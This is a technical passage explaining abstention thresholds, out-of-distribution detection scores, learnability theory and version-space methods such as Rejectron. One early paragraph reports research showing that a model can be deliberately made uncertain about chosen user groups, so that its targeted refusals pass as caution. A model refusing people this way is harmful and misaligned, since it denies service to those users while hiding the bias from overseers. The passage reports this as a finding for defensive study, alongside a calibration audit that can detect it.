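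### Whose costs set the threshold?

The organisation that runs a system often sets the threshold, and it may not bear the same consequences as the people affected. Suppose a hospital is liable for wrong readings but not for delays, and treats abstaining as 5% as bad as an error. Its threshold is then 0.95. For a patient whose condition is getting worse, a delay might be 30% as bad as an error, which would make the right threshold 0.7. If the program has an 80% chance of being right, it abstains even though this patient would be better off with the answer. An organisation that pays for every human review but not for the harm its errors cause has an incentive to set the threshold too low.

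The same threshold can also affect groups differently. If a model was trained on few examples from one group and is less confident about its members, it will abstain on them more often, and they will face more of the delays.

An organisation could even produce this effect deliberately. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that someone can make a model uncertain about chosen groups of users while keeping its overall accuracy high. The system then refuses to serve those people, and the refusals look like ordinary caution. Rabanser's defence includes a calibration audit, which can reveal that the model is right about these people much more often than its stated confidence implies.

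An audit of this kind can't detect when a threshold is unfair because it leaves out the harm to some people, as the model's probabilities may still be accurate. To find this problem, the people affected need to know how much harm the organisation assumed an error and an abstention would each cause, and have some way to challenge those assumptions.

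## Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

A confidence threshold is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses, and engineers can check those probabilities only on inputs like the ones they have collected. To flag unfamiliar inputs, they add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which gives every input a familiarity score and raises a warning when the score falls below a threshold.

### A score and a threshold

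An engineer can set the threshold without any unfamiliar inputs, for instance so that the detector accepts 95% of held-out familiar inputs and wrongly flags the other 5%. Measuring how many unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts requires examples of them, which usually come from another dataset. The share of these examples accepted at the 95% threshold is called FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate.

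Another common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), covers all thresholds at once. The curve plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define AUROC more simply as the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, with a tie counting as half. If three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two OOD inputs score 0.7 and 0.3, the familiar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average.

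Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector flags 90 of them along with 5% of the familiar ones. It raises 585 warnings, of which 495 are false, so an operator who checks them all will find an OOD input about once in every six or seven checks.

Results also depend heavily on which OOD examples the engineer chooses. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes far OOD inputs, which have little in common with the training classes, from near ones, such as a dog breed that was missing from a breed classifier's training data. In an easy test, Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and then gave it pictures of clothing. The network's uncertainty separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.97, but it was very low for some of the clothing and high for some badly written digits.

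### What the common scores take in

In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using the classifier's own confidence as the familiarity score. If f₁ to f_K are the raw scores, or logits, that a network gives its K classes, this is the maximum softmax probability:

s(x) = max_k exp(f_k) / Σ_c exp(f_c)

Shiyu Liang and colleagues refined it in 2018 by dividing the logits by a temperature and slightly altering the input before scoring it.

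The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With logits of 2 for cat and 0 for dog, a network is 88% confident in "cat", and with logits of 12 and 10 it is equally confident. Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed a score in 2020 that keeps the overall level, the energy score:

s(x) = T log Σ_c exp(f_c / T)

At temperature T = 1, the two cases score about 2.1 and 12.1. A low score means that no class received much support, which the softmax probabilities don't show.

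Other scores use the features, the numbers that the network's last hidden layer computes before it chooses a class. In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues measured how far an input's features e(x) are from the average features μ_c of the nearest class, using the Mahalanobis distance:

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. Dividing by it makes a deviation count for more where the training data varies little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10 among cats. An input that differs from the average cat by 5 in only the first feature has a squared distance of 25, while one that differs by 5 in only the second has a squared distance of 0.25.

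This works best when each class forms a single rounded cloud. Yiyou Sun and colleagues avoided that assumption in 2022 by using the distance to the k-th nearest training example:

s(x) = −‖e(x) − e(x₍ₖ₎)‖

Ensembles provide a different kind of signal. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues popularised them in 2017 as a way to estimate uncertainty. Engineers train several networks from different random starting points and compare their predictions. If H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its probability, the disagreement is

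H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

If two networks each assign 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog", their average prediction is also an even split and their disagreement is zero, which suggests that the picture is ambiguous. If one assigns 100% to "cat" and the other 100% to "dog", the average is the same, but the disagreement is at its maximum of one bit, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

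Finally, a generative model can learn the distribution of the inputs without any labels and score a new input by its log-likelihood, log p(x). In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that such models could give images from a different dataset a higher likelihood than images like those they were trained on. Jie Ren and colleagues attributed this to the background of the images, and in 2019 they proposed subtracting the log-likelihood under a second model that had learned only background statistics. Valdenegro-Toro points out that this method requires first working out what counts as background in the data.

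| Score | What it takes in | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Differences between logits | Does one known label clearly beat the others? |
| Energy | Overall level of the logits | Does any known label have strong support? |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features and class averages | Are the features typical of some known class? |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Features and stored examples | Did some training examples have similar features? |
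| Ensemble disagreement | Predictions of several networks | Do networks with the same training give different answers? |
| Likelihood | The input itself | Is this input probable under the model of the training data? |

### The case that these are the wrong questions

The table does not include the question of whether the input came from a different distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that answering these other questions instead causes errors that no better formula can remove.

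In their simplest demonstration, they trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of new examples correctly. A network can learn to tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning anything that separates cats from dogs, and when they tested this one on dogs, its features for them overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting dogs, barely better than chance. Another small network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it labelled real trucks.

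Li and colleagues built an oracle to measure how much of the error comes from the features themselves. They used four networks trained on ImageNet and three OOD datasets: textures, photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from classes outside ImageNet's thousand. For each pair of network and dataset, they trained a linear classifier to tell familiar features from OOD ones. A real detector can't be trained this way because its designers don't have the OOD data in advance. On the harder datasets, even the oracle made mistakes on held-out images. They treat the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC as irreducible error for any score that uses those features. That is slightly too strong, since a curved boundary might separate some images that a linear one cannot.

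Real detectors did much worse than the oracle, mainly because they gave weight to irrelevant features. The researchers used both the familiar and the OOD images to reduce the features to between 32 and 256 combined directions, and kept the number of directions that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the two vision transformers tested, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

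A designer can't choose the directions in advance, because the useful ones depend on the kind of novelty. The 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the same detector worse on textures and iNaturalist. Features that distinguish a striped cloth from ImageNet's objects won't necessarily distinguish an unknown plant from them.

With scores based on the logits, a familiar input can also look novel because its label is uncertain. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network is unsure. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC fell to about 0.6. Conversely, networks were as confident about unfamiliar striped textures as about familiar images. Across 14 networks and the three OOD datasets, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, so it accepted about two-thirds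 of the OOD images.

How much this matters depends on the detector's purpose. If it is meant to decide when to withhold an answer, low confidence in a photograph with several correct labels may be a good reason to abstain, even though the photograph is familiar. The dogs mistaken for trucks are a problem whether the detector is meant to decide when to withhold or to identify unfamiliar inputs. A score that measures something other than novelty can still be useful evidence of it, as the test with digits and clothing shows, but an engineer can't assume that it will be equally useful for other kinds of novelty.

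### Remedies that help only sometimes

Li and colleagues then tested the usual ways of improving detection. Combining a feature score with a logit score helped some networks on the textures dataset, but gave no clear advantage on the other two datasets. When the features of familiar and OOD images overlap, the logits overlap too, because the network computes logits from features.

Outlier exposure changes the training instead. Designers collect a set of outliers and add a term to the loss that rewards the network for dividing its probability evenly over the classes when it sees one. If u is that even split and α sets the weight of the new term, the loss is

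E_familiar ℓ(f(x), y) + α E_outliers ℓ(f(x′), u)

A CIFAR-10 network with this training became better at detecting most new classes, although not handwritten digits. It became worse at recognising familiar classes under covariate shift, such as in blurred or noisy photographs, where its accuracy fell by more than 10%. The training had made the network less confident on many inputs that it could previously label correctly.

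Designers can also add an extra class for "anything else". Researchers trained one such classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, because they resemble cups, but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Li and colleagues criticize ensembles and other methods that measure uncertainty about the model. They argue that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulates and would vanish with unlimited familiar data, even though OOD inputs would still exist. When they trained a single linear layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, OOD detection did get worse as they added data. The argument is strongest for simple models like this one. If a hypothesis class contains both the camel rule and the sand rule, more photographs of camels in deserts would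 never remove the uncertainty about which rule is right, because both rules fit them.

Larger networks with more varied training detected OOD images better, but progress on ImageNet-OOD was slow. Even the largest network in the comparison, trained on internet-scale data, had more than 5% irreducible error as measured by the oracle. Some networks that did especially well had already been trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come.

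Generative models have a different weakness. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs follow the same distribution but with mean 2. A generative model with the correct mean of 0 has an AUROC of about 0.86, because it scores −2 and 2 as equally unfamiliar. If we make the model worse by moving its mean far to the left, it scores larger inputs as more unfamiliar, and the AUROC rises to 0.92.

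Likelihood can also reflect irrelevant details. If training data is half cats, divided evenly among 10 breeds, and half dogs, divided evenly among 1,000 breeds, an accurate model of the breeds would make a typical dog 100 times less probable than a typical cat. That difference doesn't help detect that a chair is unfamiliar. Someone has to decide which differences count as novelty before a model can measure it.

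### Results from 2026

If the right features depend on the kind of novelty, a detector tuned on one OOD dataset should do worse on another. Lee and Kang (2026) measured this drop in *Dataset identity, not novelty*. Researchers who tune detectors on OOD images usually test them on different images from the same dataset. This rules out memorisation of individual images, but the detector may still have learned to recognise the dataset. Lee and Kang therefore also tested each detector on a dataset not used for tuning. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, averaged over 11 networks for ImageNet and 6 for CIFAR-100.

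| Detector | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning on OOD data | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Linear rule on 13 summary scores | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Linear rule on all features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On ImageNet, about three-quarters of the apparent gain from the most flexible linear rule disappeared on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, the rule did worse than an untuned detector. Ordinary overfitting doesn't easily explain this, because adding parameters while keeping the same 13 inputs barely changed performance on new datasets. Whether the detector could tell which familiar class an image was near mattered more, because that information helps it recognise a particular dataset. The common practice of choosing a single constant on a designated validation dataset did not inflate results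 on either benchmark.

In the oracle experiment, a linear rule fitted using the right OOD dataset can separate it from ImageNet almost perfectly in many networks. The features therefore often contain the information needed to tell the two apart, but it is difficult to know which part of that information to use.

Part of that separation may come from differences in how the datasets were collected, such as image style or quality. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* by looking for OOD images within ImageNet itself. They started with 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of the thousand classes. Using reverse image searches and AI descriptions, annotators confirmed that 655 of them show something outside those classes, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish originally labelled an electric ray.

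The researchers tried 21 scores on eight classifiers. The best combination, a variant of the Mahalanobis score on a very large network, still had an FPR@95 of 64.4%. Even with models that match images to text included, no combination got below 51%. The images are unusually hard because human checkers had already accepted each one as a member of some ImageNet class. But a deployed classifier will also encounter lookalikes, and these results are a better guide to how it will handle them than tests with textures are.

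Models that match images to text can recognise classes from their names alone, but their broad training does not always enable them to detect unfamiliar inputs. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested detectors based on one such model, CLIP, on industrial photographs of almonds. The detectors performed poorly, which the study attributes to how little such material CLIP had seen in training. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) concludes that a ranking of these detectors on one task does not carry over to others. For text, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports more encouraging evidence that large language models can detect OOD inputs without extra training.

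### What familiar examples can teach a detector

Fang and colleagues call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples and no OOD ones, gets as close as we like to the best rule in its hypothesis class. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of familiar and OOD distributions under consideration.

If every pair is allowed, they prove that this is impossible for any hypothesis class containing more than one rule for accepting or rejecting inputs, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose a digit reader sometimes receives letters. A plain circle could be a zero or the letter O, and whether the reader should accept it depends on how often letters turn up, which training on digits can't reveal.

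Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result, which holds even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. It applies to hypothesis classes of finite VC dimension, a measure of how many inputs a class can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension makes learning possible in ordinary classification, but here it leaves the detector unable to draw a boundary that suits every possible familiar distribution.

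Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which detection can succeed. One is that the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images meet this condition in theory, but the number of possible CIFAR-sized images has about 7,400 digits, and in the worst case the detector would have to be trained on most of the familiar ones. A more useful condition is that OOD inputs always keep some minimum distance from familiar ones and all inputs lie in a bounded region. A nearest-neighbour detector then eventually succeeds. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

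Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) thought these results too pessimistic, since detectors do reasonably well on many benchmarks. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, they distinguished two meanings of "learnable". Detection is uniformly learnable if we can say in advance how many examples will be enough, whatever the distributions. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always ends up with a good detector, but we can't say in advance how many examples it will need.

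One learner accepts an input only if no out-of-distribution (OOD) distribution consistent with the examples so far could have produced it. If we know that OOD inputs are always more than a distance τ from familiar ones, the learner accepts everything within τ of a training example. Suppose the examples fill the ranges from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3, and τ is 0.5. The learner then accepts inputs from −3.5 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 3.5, and withholds at 0. It never accepts an OOD input, but it sometimes rejects familiar ones, which happens less often as examples accumulate.

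| What we know about familiar and OOD inputs | Sample size known in advance | Sample size not known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | not learnable | not learnable |
| They are at least a known distance apart | learnable if the familiar region has a known maximum size | learnable |
| They never overlap, and one of the two densities changes smoothly, within known limits | learnable if the familiar region has a known maximum size | learnable |
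| They never overlap, and the familiar region is convex (two or more dimensions) | not learnable | not learnable |
| As above, and the familiar distribution has a density | not learnable | learnable |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that finite VC dimension is enough whenever the hypothesis class contains a perfect rule. In the counterexample, each rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. The OOD inputs all equal the excluded number, and a learner cannot identify it from any finite sample of the others.

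In the last row, the learner accepts any input inside the convex hull of its examples. It eventually succeeds, but this can take a very long time because, with many features, even the hull of a million photographs excludes most new photographs.

Garov and Chaudhuri thus show that detection is possible in more situations than the earlier theorems suggested. Each positive result still relies on a fact about the domain that a detector can't learn from the familiar examples, such as the width of the gap. If that fact is false, the detector can fail. The network that confused dogs with cats had practically no gap between them in its features, so a detector that assumed one would have accepted most of the dogs.

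### Declared limits and several monitors

Engineers who build safety-critical systems can supply some of these facts themselves. They specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which they commit to the system being safe, such as a type of road, a maximum wind speed or a maximum rainfall. Many of these limits can be checked without a learned detector, for example by using a rain gauge to tell whether the rain is too heavy.

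A familiarity score may catch a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside a European car's declared domain, or a rare European sign, which is inside that domain but has few training examples. Hodge and colleagues add a third case, in which the training data covers a sign but the model failed to learn it, for instance because its designers chose training settings that gave the best overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on that sign. The score may miss this failure because the sign resembles the training data, so engineers need accuracy tests to find it.

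They recommend writing the detector's requirements as numbers, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate, because "a robust OOD detector" doesn't give developers a measurable target. They also recommend monitoring at several levels, from sensor readings and the flow of data to the model's outputs and the behaviour of the whole system. Suppose one software module reports the temperature in Fahrenheit and another reads it as Celsius. A reading of 30 is ordinary on either scale, so it would probably be scored as familiar, but comparing it with a second thermometer would expose the fault.

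Monitors also have to detect both sudden and gradual changes. When the lights fail in a warehouse, a robot's camera images change at once. An agricultural robot sees plants grow over weeks, so the distribution of its images can shift without any single image looking strange. Engineers can detect this drift by comparing batches of recent inputs with the training data.

Each warning needs a planned response. A system may call an operator, switch to a lower-performance fallback, or alert engineers to retrain the model and revise the safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe). Researchers have also used novelty scores to decide when an agent should ask for help, for example in the video game CoinRun.

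### When a shift does harm

We could detect every shift and still not know which ones matter. Li and colleagues point out that designers try to make networks insensitive to many changes, such as an object's position in the picture, so that the answer stays right. The better they succeed, the harder it is to detect the change from the network's output.

In one of their experiments, they took a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on sentence pairs from image captions, which were not in its training data. Using the model's uncertainty scores and the usual threshold, they accepted about 95% of the new pairs, which counts as a failure in OOD detection. But the same three labels apply to the new pairs, so accepting a pair does harm only if the model labels it wrongly, and FPR@95 doesn't measure that.

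Treating all unfamiliar inputs alike leads to avoidable errors or abstentions. Suppose a detector flags 100 pictures for the cat-and-dog classifier, of which 80 show cats and dogs at night and 20 show foxes. The classifier labels 90% of the night pictures correctly and none of the foxes. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for an abstention, answering all 100 gives a total penalty of 28. Withholding on all of them reduces the total to 20 but produces 72 false abstentions. A system that could tell the two groups apart would answer the night pictures and withhold on the foxes, for a total penalty of 12.

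Engineers need labelled examples of each kind of shift so that they can measure accuracy for each separately and respond to each differently. For example, Hodge and colleagues suggest that a vehicle may have to treat a blurred road sign differently from a sign it has never seen.

Some harmful changes leave the inputs unchanged. If a new law bans drones from an area, the camera's view stays the same, but the right action is different. No score computed from the image can detect this, so someone has to tell the system about the law. Some inputs are also far from the training data but still harmless, like the distant wave-pattern queries whose answers the data determined.

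## Answering only where every surviving hypothesis agrees

A familiarity score is only indirect evidence about whether the training data settle an input's answer. Given a hypothesis class, we can check this directly using the version space, which is the set of rules in the class that fit every training example. The system labels a new input if all of these rules give it the same label, and abstains otherwise.

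### The same examples under three classes

Suppose the inputs are numbers. The training examples at 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the label 0, and those at 5, 6, 7 and 8 have the label 1.

A threshold rule gives the label 0 to every number below some cut-off and 1 to the rest. To fit the examples, the cut-off must be above 3 and no higher than 5. Every rule that fits them gives 100 the label 1, even though 100 is far beyond the last example. These rules disagree about 4, which lies between two examples, because the cut-off could be 3.5 or 4.5.

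An interval rule gives the label 1 inside one stretch of the line and 0 everywhere else. The stretch has to start between 3 and 5 and include 8, but it could end at 9 or at 1,000, so 100 could now have either label. The label of −50 must still be 0, because a stretch that covered both −50 and 5 would also cover 3, which has the label 0.

If a rule may use two separate intervals, the examples don't determine the label of any new number. A tiny extra interval could cover any new number, and a tiny gap could exclude a number between any two examples labelled 1.

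| New input | Thresholds | One interval | Up to two intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0 | 0 | open |
| 4 | open | open | open |
| 6.5 | 1 | 1 | open |
| 100 | 1 | open | open |

A detector based on distance would flag 100 first under all three classes. It would accept 4, whose label none of the classes settles.

If the true rule is in the class, it is also in the version space, so a system that answers only where all the surviving rules agree is never wrong. A system that must never be wrong cannot answer more inputs than this, because wherever two surviving rules disagree, either could be the true one.

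### Learners that must never be wrong

In 1988 Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan studied learners that had to make no errors and reject few inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites Jyrki Kivinen's 1990 proof that learning rectangles to this standard can take exponentially many examples, even if the training and test inputs come from the same uniform distribution.

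Simpler classes do much better. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the trade-off between risk and coverage when every training label is correct. Answering only where the version space agrees, which they called the consistent selective strategy, is the zero-risk end of that trade-off. With thresholds, if 100 training examples fall at random over a range, the gap around the true cut-off averages about 2% of the range, so the system abstains on only about 2% of new inputs.

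When some training labels may be wrong, a learner that discards every rule that disagrees with a label could discard the best one. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed in *Agnostic Selective Classification* that a learner can still match the best rule in the class on the inputs it answers. The share of inputs it rejects depends on a quantity called the disagreement coefficient.

*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) explains how to calculate the disagreement coefficient. The calculation starts with all the rules that differ from the true rule on at most a share *r* of inputs. The share of inputs on which any of these rules disagree is divided by *r*, and the coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all *r*. For thresholds it is 2, because the cut-off can move by *r* in either direction. If the rules are intervals and the true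 rule labels everything 0, any short interval differs from the true rule on very few inputs, but the short intervals together cover the whole line. The ratio is then 1/*r*, which grows without limit as *r* shrinks.

A system can also use this check to decide when to request a label. In 1994 David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner proposed an algorithm that requests a label only if the surviving rules disagree about the input. With thresholds and the eight examples above, it would request a label for 4 but not for 7. If the label for 4 were 1, the cut-off would have to lie between 3 and 4, which would halve the region of disagreement.

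Lihong Li, Michael Littman and colleagues studied a stricter version called "knows what it knows" learning. Inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner may say "I don't know" and then see the label, but every answer it gives must be accurate. Suppose there are 1,000 possible rules, each giving the label 1 to a different single input. The learner may have to say "I don't know" 999 times, eliminating one rule each time. If mistakes were allowed, it could follow the majority of the surviving rules and make at most nine, since each mistake would eliminate at least half of them. Amin Sayedi and colleagues studied trade-offs between making mistakes and saying "I don't know". For thresholds on a continuous line, there is no limit on either, because an adversary can keep choosing inputs inside the remaining gap.

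### When the rules never all agree

Requiring every surviving hypothesis to agree can fail badly even when new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose engineers test a machine at 100 temperatures spread evenly between 0 and 10 degrees, and it never jams. They know that if it jams at all, it jams only within a single band of temperatures.

If nobody has tested exactly 4.32 degrees, the surviving rules disagree about whether it is safe, because one of them could place a very narrow band around it. The same holds for every untested temperature, so the system abstains on all of them. More tests would not help, because a narrower band could always fit between the tested temperatures. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, note that requiring strict agreement can lead to abstention on every test input even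 when the training and test distributions are identical.

Yet "it won't jam" would nearly always be right for new temperatures from the same range. A narrow band of jamming temperatures would contain few of them, and a wide band would probably have contained one of the tests. The strict rule still withholds the answer because it allows no possibility of error in any single answer, however unlikely.

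### Rejecting inputs that could be wrong together

Goldwasser and colleagues limit the share of errors instead of ruling out every error. Their learner also receives the unlabeled test inputs before it selects which to reject. This suits systems that process inputs in batches, such as one that reviews the day's lung scans overnight.

Let P be the distribution of the training inputs and Q that of the test inputs. A learner meets the standard called PQ learning if, with high probability, the share of inputs from Q that it answers wrongly plus the share of inputs from P that it rejects is at most a chosen ε.

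Rejections are counted on P because no fixed limit on rejections from Q is possible. If every test input is of a new kind, the learner may have to reject them all. A limit on P still prevents needless rejection, because the share rejected from Q is at most the share rejected from P plus the total variation distance, TV(P,Q). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

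Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier *h* on the labelled examples.
2. Among the rules that fit all the training examples, find the one that disagrees with *h* on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If it disagrees on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which it disagrees with *h* and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop and answer the remaining inputs with *h*.

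Suppose 70 of the machine's next 100 temperature readings are spread evenly between 0 and 10 degrees, the other 30 are between 20 and 21, and ε is 10%. The classifier predicts that the machine never jams. The rule "it jams between 20 and 21 degrees" also fits all the tests but disagrees with the classifier on 30% of the readings, so Rejectron rejects those 30. After that, a band that avoids every tested temperature can cover only one more reading, which is below ε, so Rejectron stops and answers the other 70.

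The true rule is always one of the candidates in step 2 because it fits the training data. When the algorithm stops, no candidate disagrees with *h* on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so *h* is wrong on at most that fraction. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it seldom rejects new inputs from P.

This guarantee does not protect an individual answer. If a reading of 100 degrees arrived the next day, the system would predict that the machine won't jam, even though the tests leave this open, because no reading in the first batch was that high.

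The number of examples needed for a useful guarantee can be large. For a class with VC dimension *d* and *n* inputs of each kind, Goldwasser and colleagues set

ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most a share ε of P and answers at most a share 2ε of Q wrongly. The VC dimension is 2 for intervals, which can label two points in every possible way but cannot label three points 1, 0, 1. With δ = 5% and 10,000 inputs of each kind, the limits are 13% for rejections and 26% for errors. A million of each brings them down to 1.5% and 3.1%. No method can improve on a rate of about √(d/n) for every class, whereas ordinary learning without a shift achieves about *d*/*n*.

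The guarantee holds even when an adversary who knows *h* chooses the test inputs. A spammer who finds one image that *h* gets wrong can send thousands of copies, and a detector that scores each copy separately will accept either all or none of them. Rejectron can find a single rival rule under which all the copies are errors. In a test on handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case letters and used a simple variant of Rejectron that needs no labels. The variant achieved high accuracy, and most of what it rejected was capital letters or repeated errors.

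They also warn against using the method to excuse poor training data. If a face classifier has seen mostly light-skinned people, collecting more varied faces is better than rejecting everyone else.

### Minimising the worst case

Kalai and Kanade start from Chow's cost model, in which an error costs 1 and an abstention costs *a*. For each way of choosing which test inputs to abstain on, they calculate the average loss under whichever surviving rule makes it largest. Then they pick the choice for which this worst-case loss is smallest:

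min over q, max over g in V, of (1/n) Σᵢ [ qᵢ a + (1 − qᵢ) |g(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ)| ]

Here V is the version space, x₁ to xₙ are the test inputs, and qᵢ is the probability of abstaining on xᵢ. Both g(xᵢ) and h(xᵢ) are either 0 or 1, so the last term counts an error wherever the surviving rule *g* disagrees with the classifier *h*. The system can calculate this without knowing the true rule or the distributions P and Q.

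For the machine's 100 readings and a = 0.1, three possible choices give:

| Choice | Total cost of abstaining | Errors in the worst case | Worst-case loss per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 | 0 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Abstain on all 100 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Abstain on the 30 between 20 and 21 degrees | 3 | 1 | 0.04 |

Answering one of those 30 would reduce the loss slightly further, to 0.039, because the worst case would still be a single error.

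Kalai and Kanade prove that the expected loss of their method is at most

a·TV(P,Q) + 2d·lg(3n) / n

where *d* is the VC dimension, lg is the logarithm to base 2, and *n* is both the number of training examples and the number of test inputs. The first term is the price of abstaining where the distributions differ. The second is roughly the error that we would expect from ordinary learning with no shift.

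Take a = 0.1, intervals with d = 2, and n = 10,000. If 70% of the test inputs come from P and 30% from a region that P never reaches, TV(P,Q) is 0.3. The first term is then 0.03 and the second is 4 × 14.9 / 10,000, or about 0.006, so the bound is about 0.036. Even if the system could identify every input from the new region, abstaining on them would add 0.03 to its loss, so being unable to identify them adds very little to the bound.

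The bound is much weaker with less data or a richer class. With only 100 readings it is 0.36, compared with 0.04 in the table. With 10,000 examples and a VC dimension of 1,000, the second term alone is about 3, so the bound rules nothing out, because the loss can't exceed 1. Large neural networks usually have VC dimensions far above 1,000.

The total variation distance can also exaggerate the harm from a shift. Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1, and Q is uniform between 0 and 0.5. The distance is 0.5, but every test input falls within the range P covers, and the error rate can at most double. Kalai and Kanade therefore give a refined bound that replaces TV(P,Q) with the amount by which Q exceeds *k* times P, and multiplies the second term by *k*. Here Q is never more than twice P, so the first term is zero when *k* = 2. With the same values of *a*, *d* and *n*, the bound falls from 0.056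 to 0.012.

The second term shrinks much faster with more data than the √(d/n) of PQ learning. When a kind of input is rare under P but common under Q, a PQ learner either rejects it, which adds to its rejections on P, or answers and risks many errors on Q. With a fixed penalty for abstaining, the system can accept the penalty without working out which distribution the input came from.

### If the true rule is outside the class

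Both guarantees assume that the true rule is in the class and doesn't change between training and use. Suppose that in the example on the line the true label is 1 from 5 to 50 and 0 elsewhere, but the designers chose a class containing only threshold rules. The surviving rules all label 100 as 1, but its true label is 0.

One more example could expose the mistake. If 60 had the label 0, no threshold would fit the data. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), which applies version spaces to causal models, treats an empty version space as proof that the true model was not in the class. But a learner that requests labels only where the surviving rules disagree would never request the label of 60, because every surviving threshold gives it the same one. Its designers should also check the labels of some inputs on which the surviving rules agree.

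A class that contains a nearly correct rule is better, but the combined rate of errors and rejections can still be much higher than that rule's error rate. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a class in which some rule has an error rate of at most η on both the training and test distributions, and show that no learner can guarantee a combined rate below the order of √η. If η is 1%, the combined rate can be around 10%.

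If the labels themselves change, as when a new law makes some images illegal, neither method can tell.

### The work of finding a rival rule

Rejectron and the min-max method both search for a surviving rule that disagrees with *h* on many test inputs by building an artificial dataset. It contains many copies of every training example with the right label, plus the test inputs with the opposite of *h*'s label. A learner that minimises errors on this dataset has to fit the training examples, because a mistake on any of them is counted many times, and it disagrees with *h* on as many test inputs as it can.

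Exact minimisation is intractable in the worst case, even for simple classes such as rules of the form "A or B or C". Engineers can train a neural network on the artificial dataset instead, but then they lose the guarantee. If training misses a rival that exists, the system will answer inputs it should have rejected.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) reduces the running time by assuming that the training inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. Its algorithm learns halfspaces, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary. For arbitrary training distributions, researchers believe that the running time must grow exponentially with the square root of the number of features. With Gaussian training inputs, it grows only as a fixed power of the number of features for any given ε. The algorithm repeatedly finds and rejects regions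 in which nearly all the test inputs are outliers.

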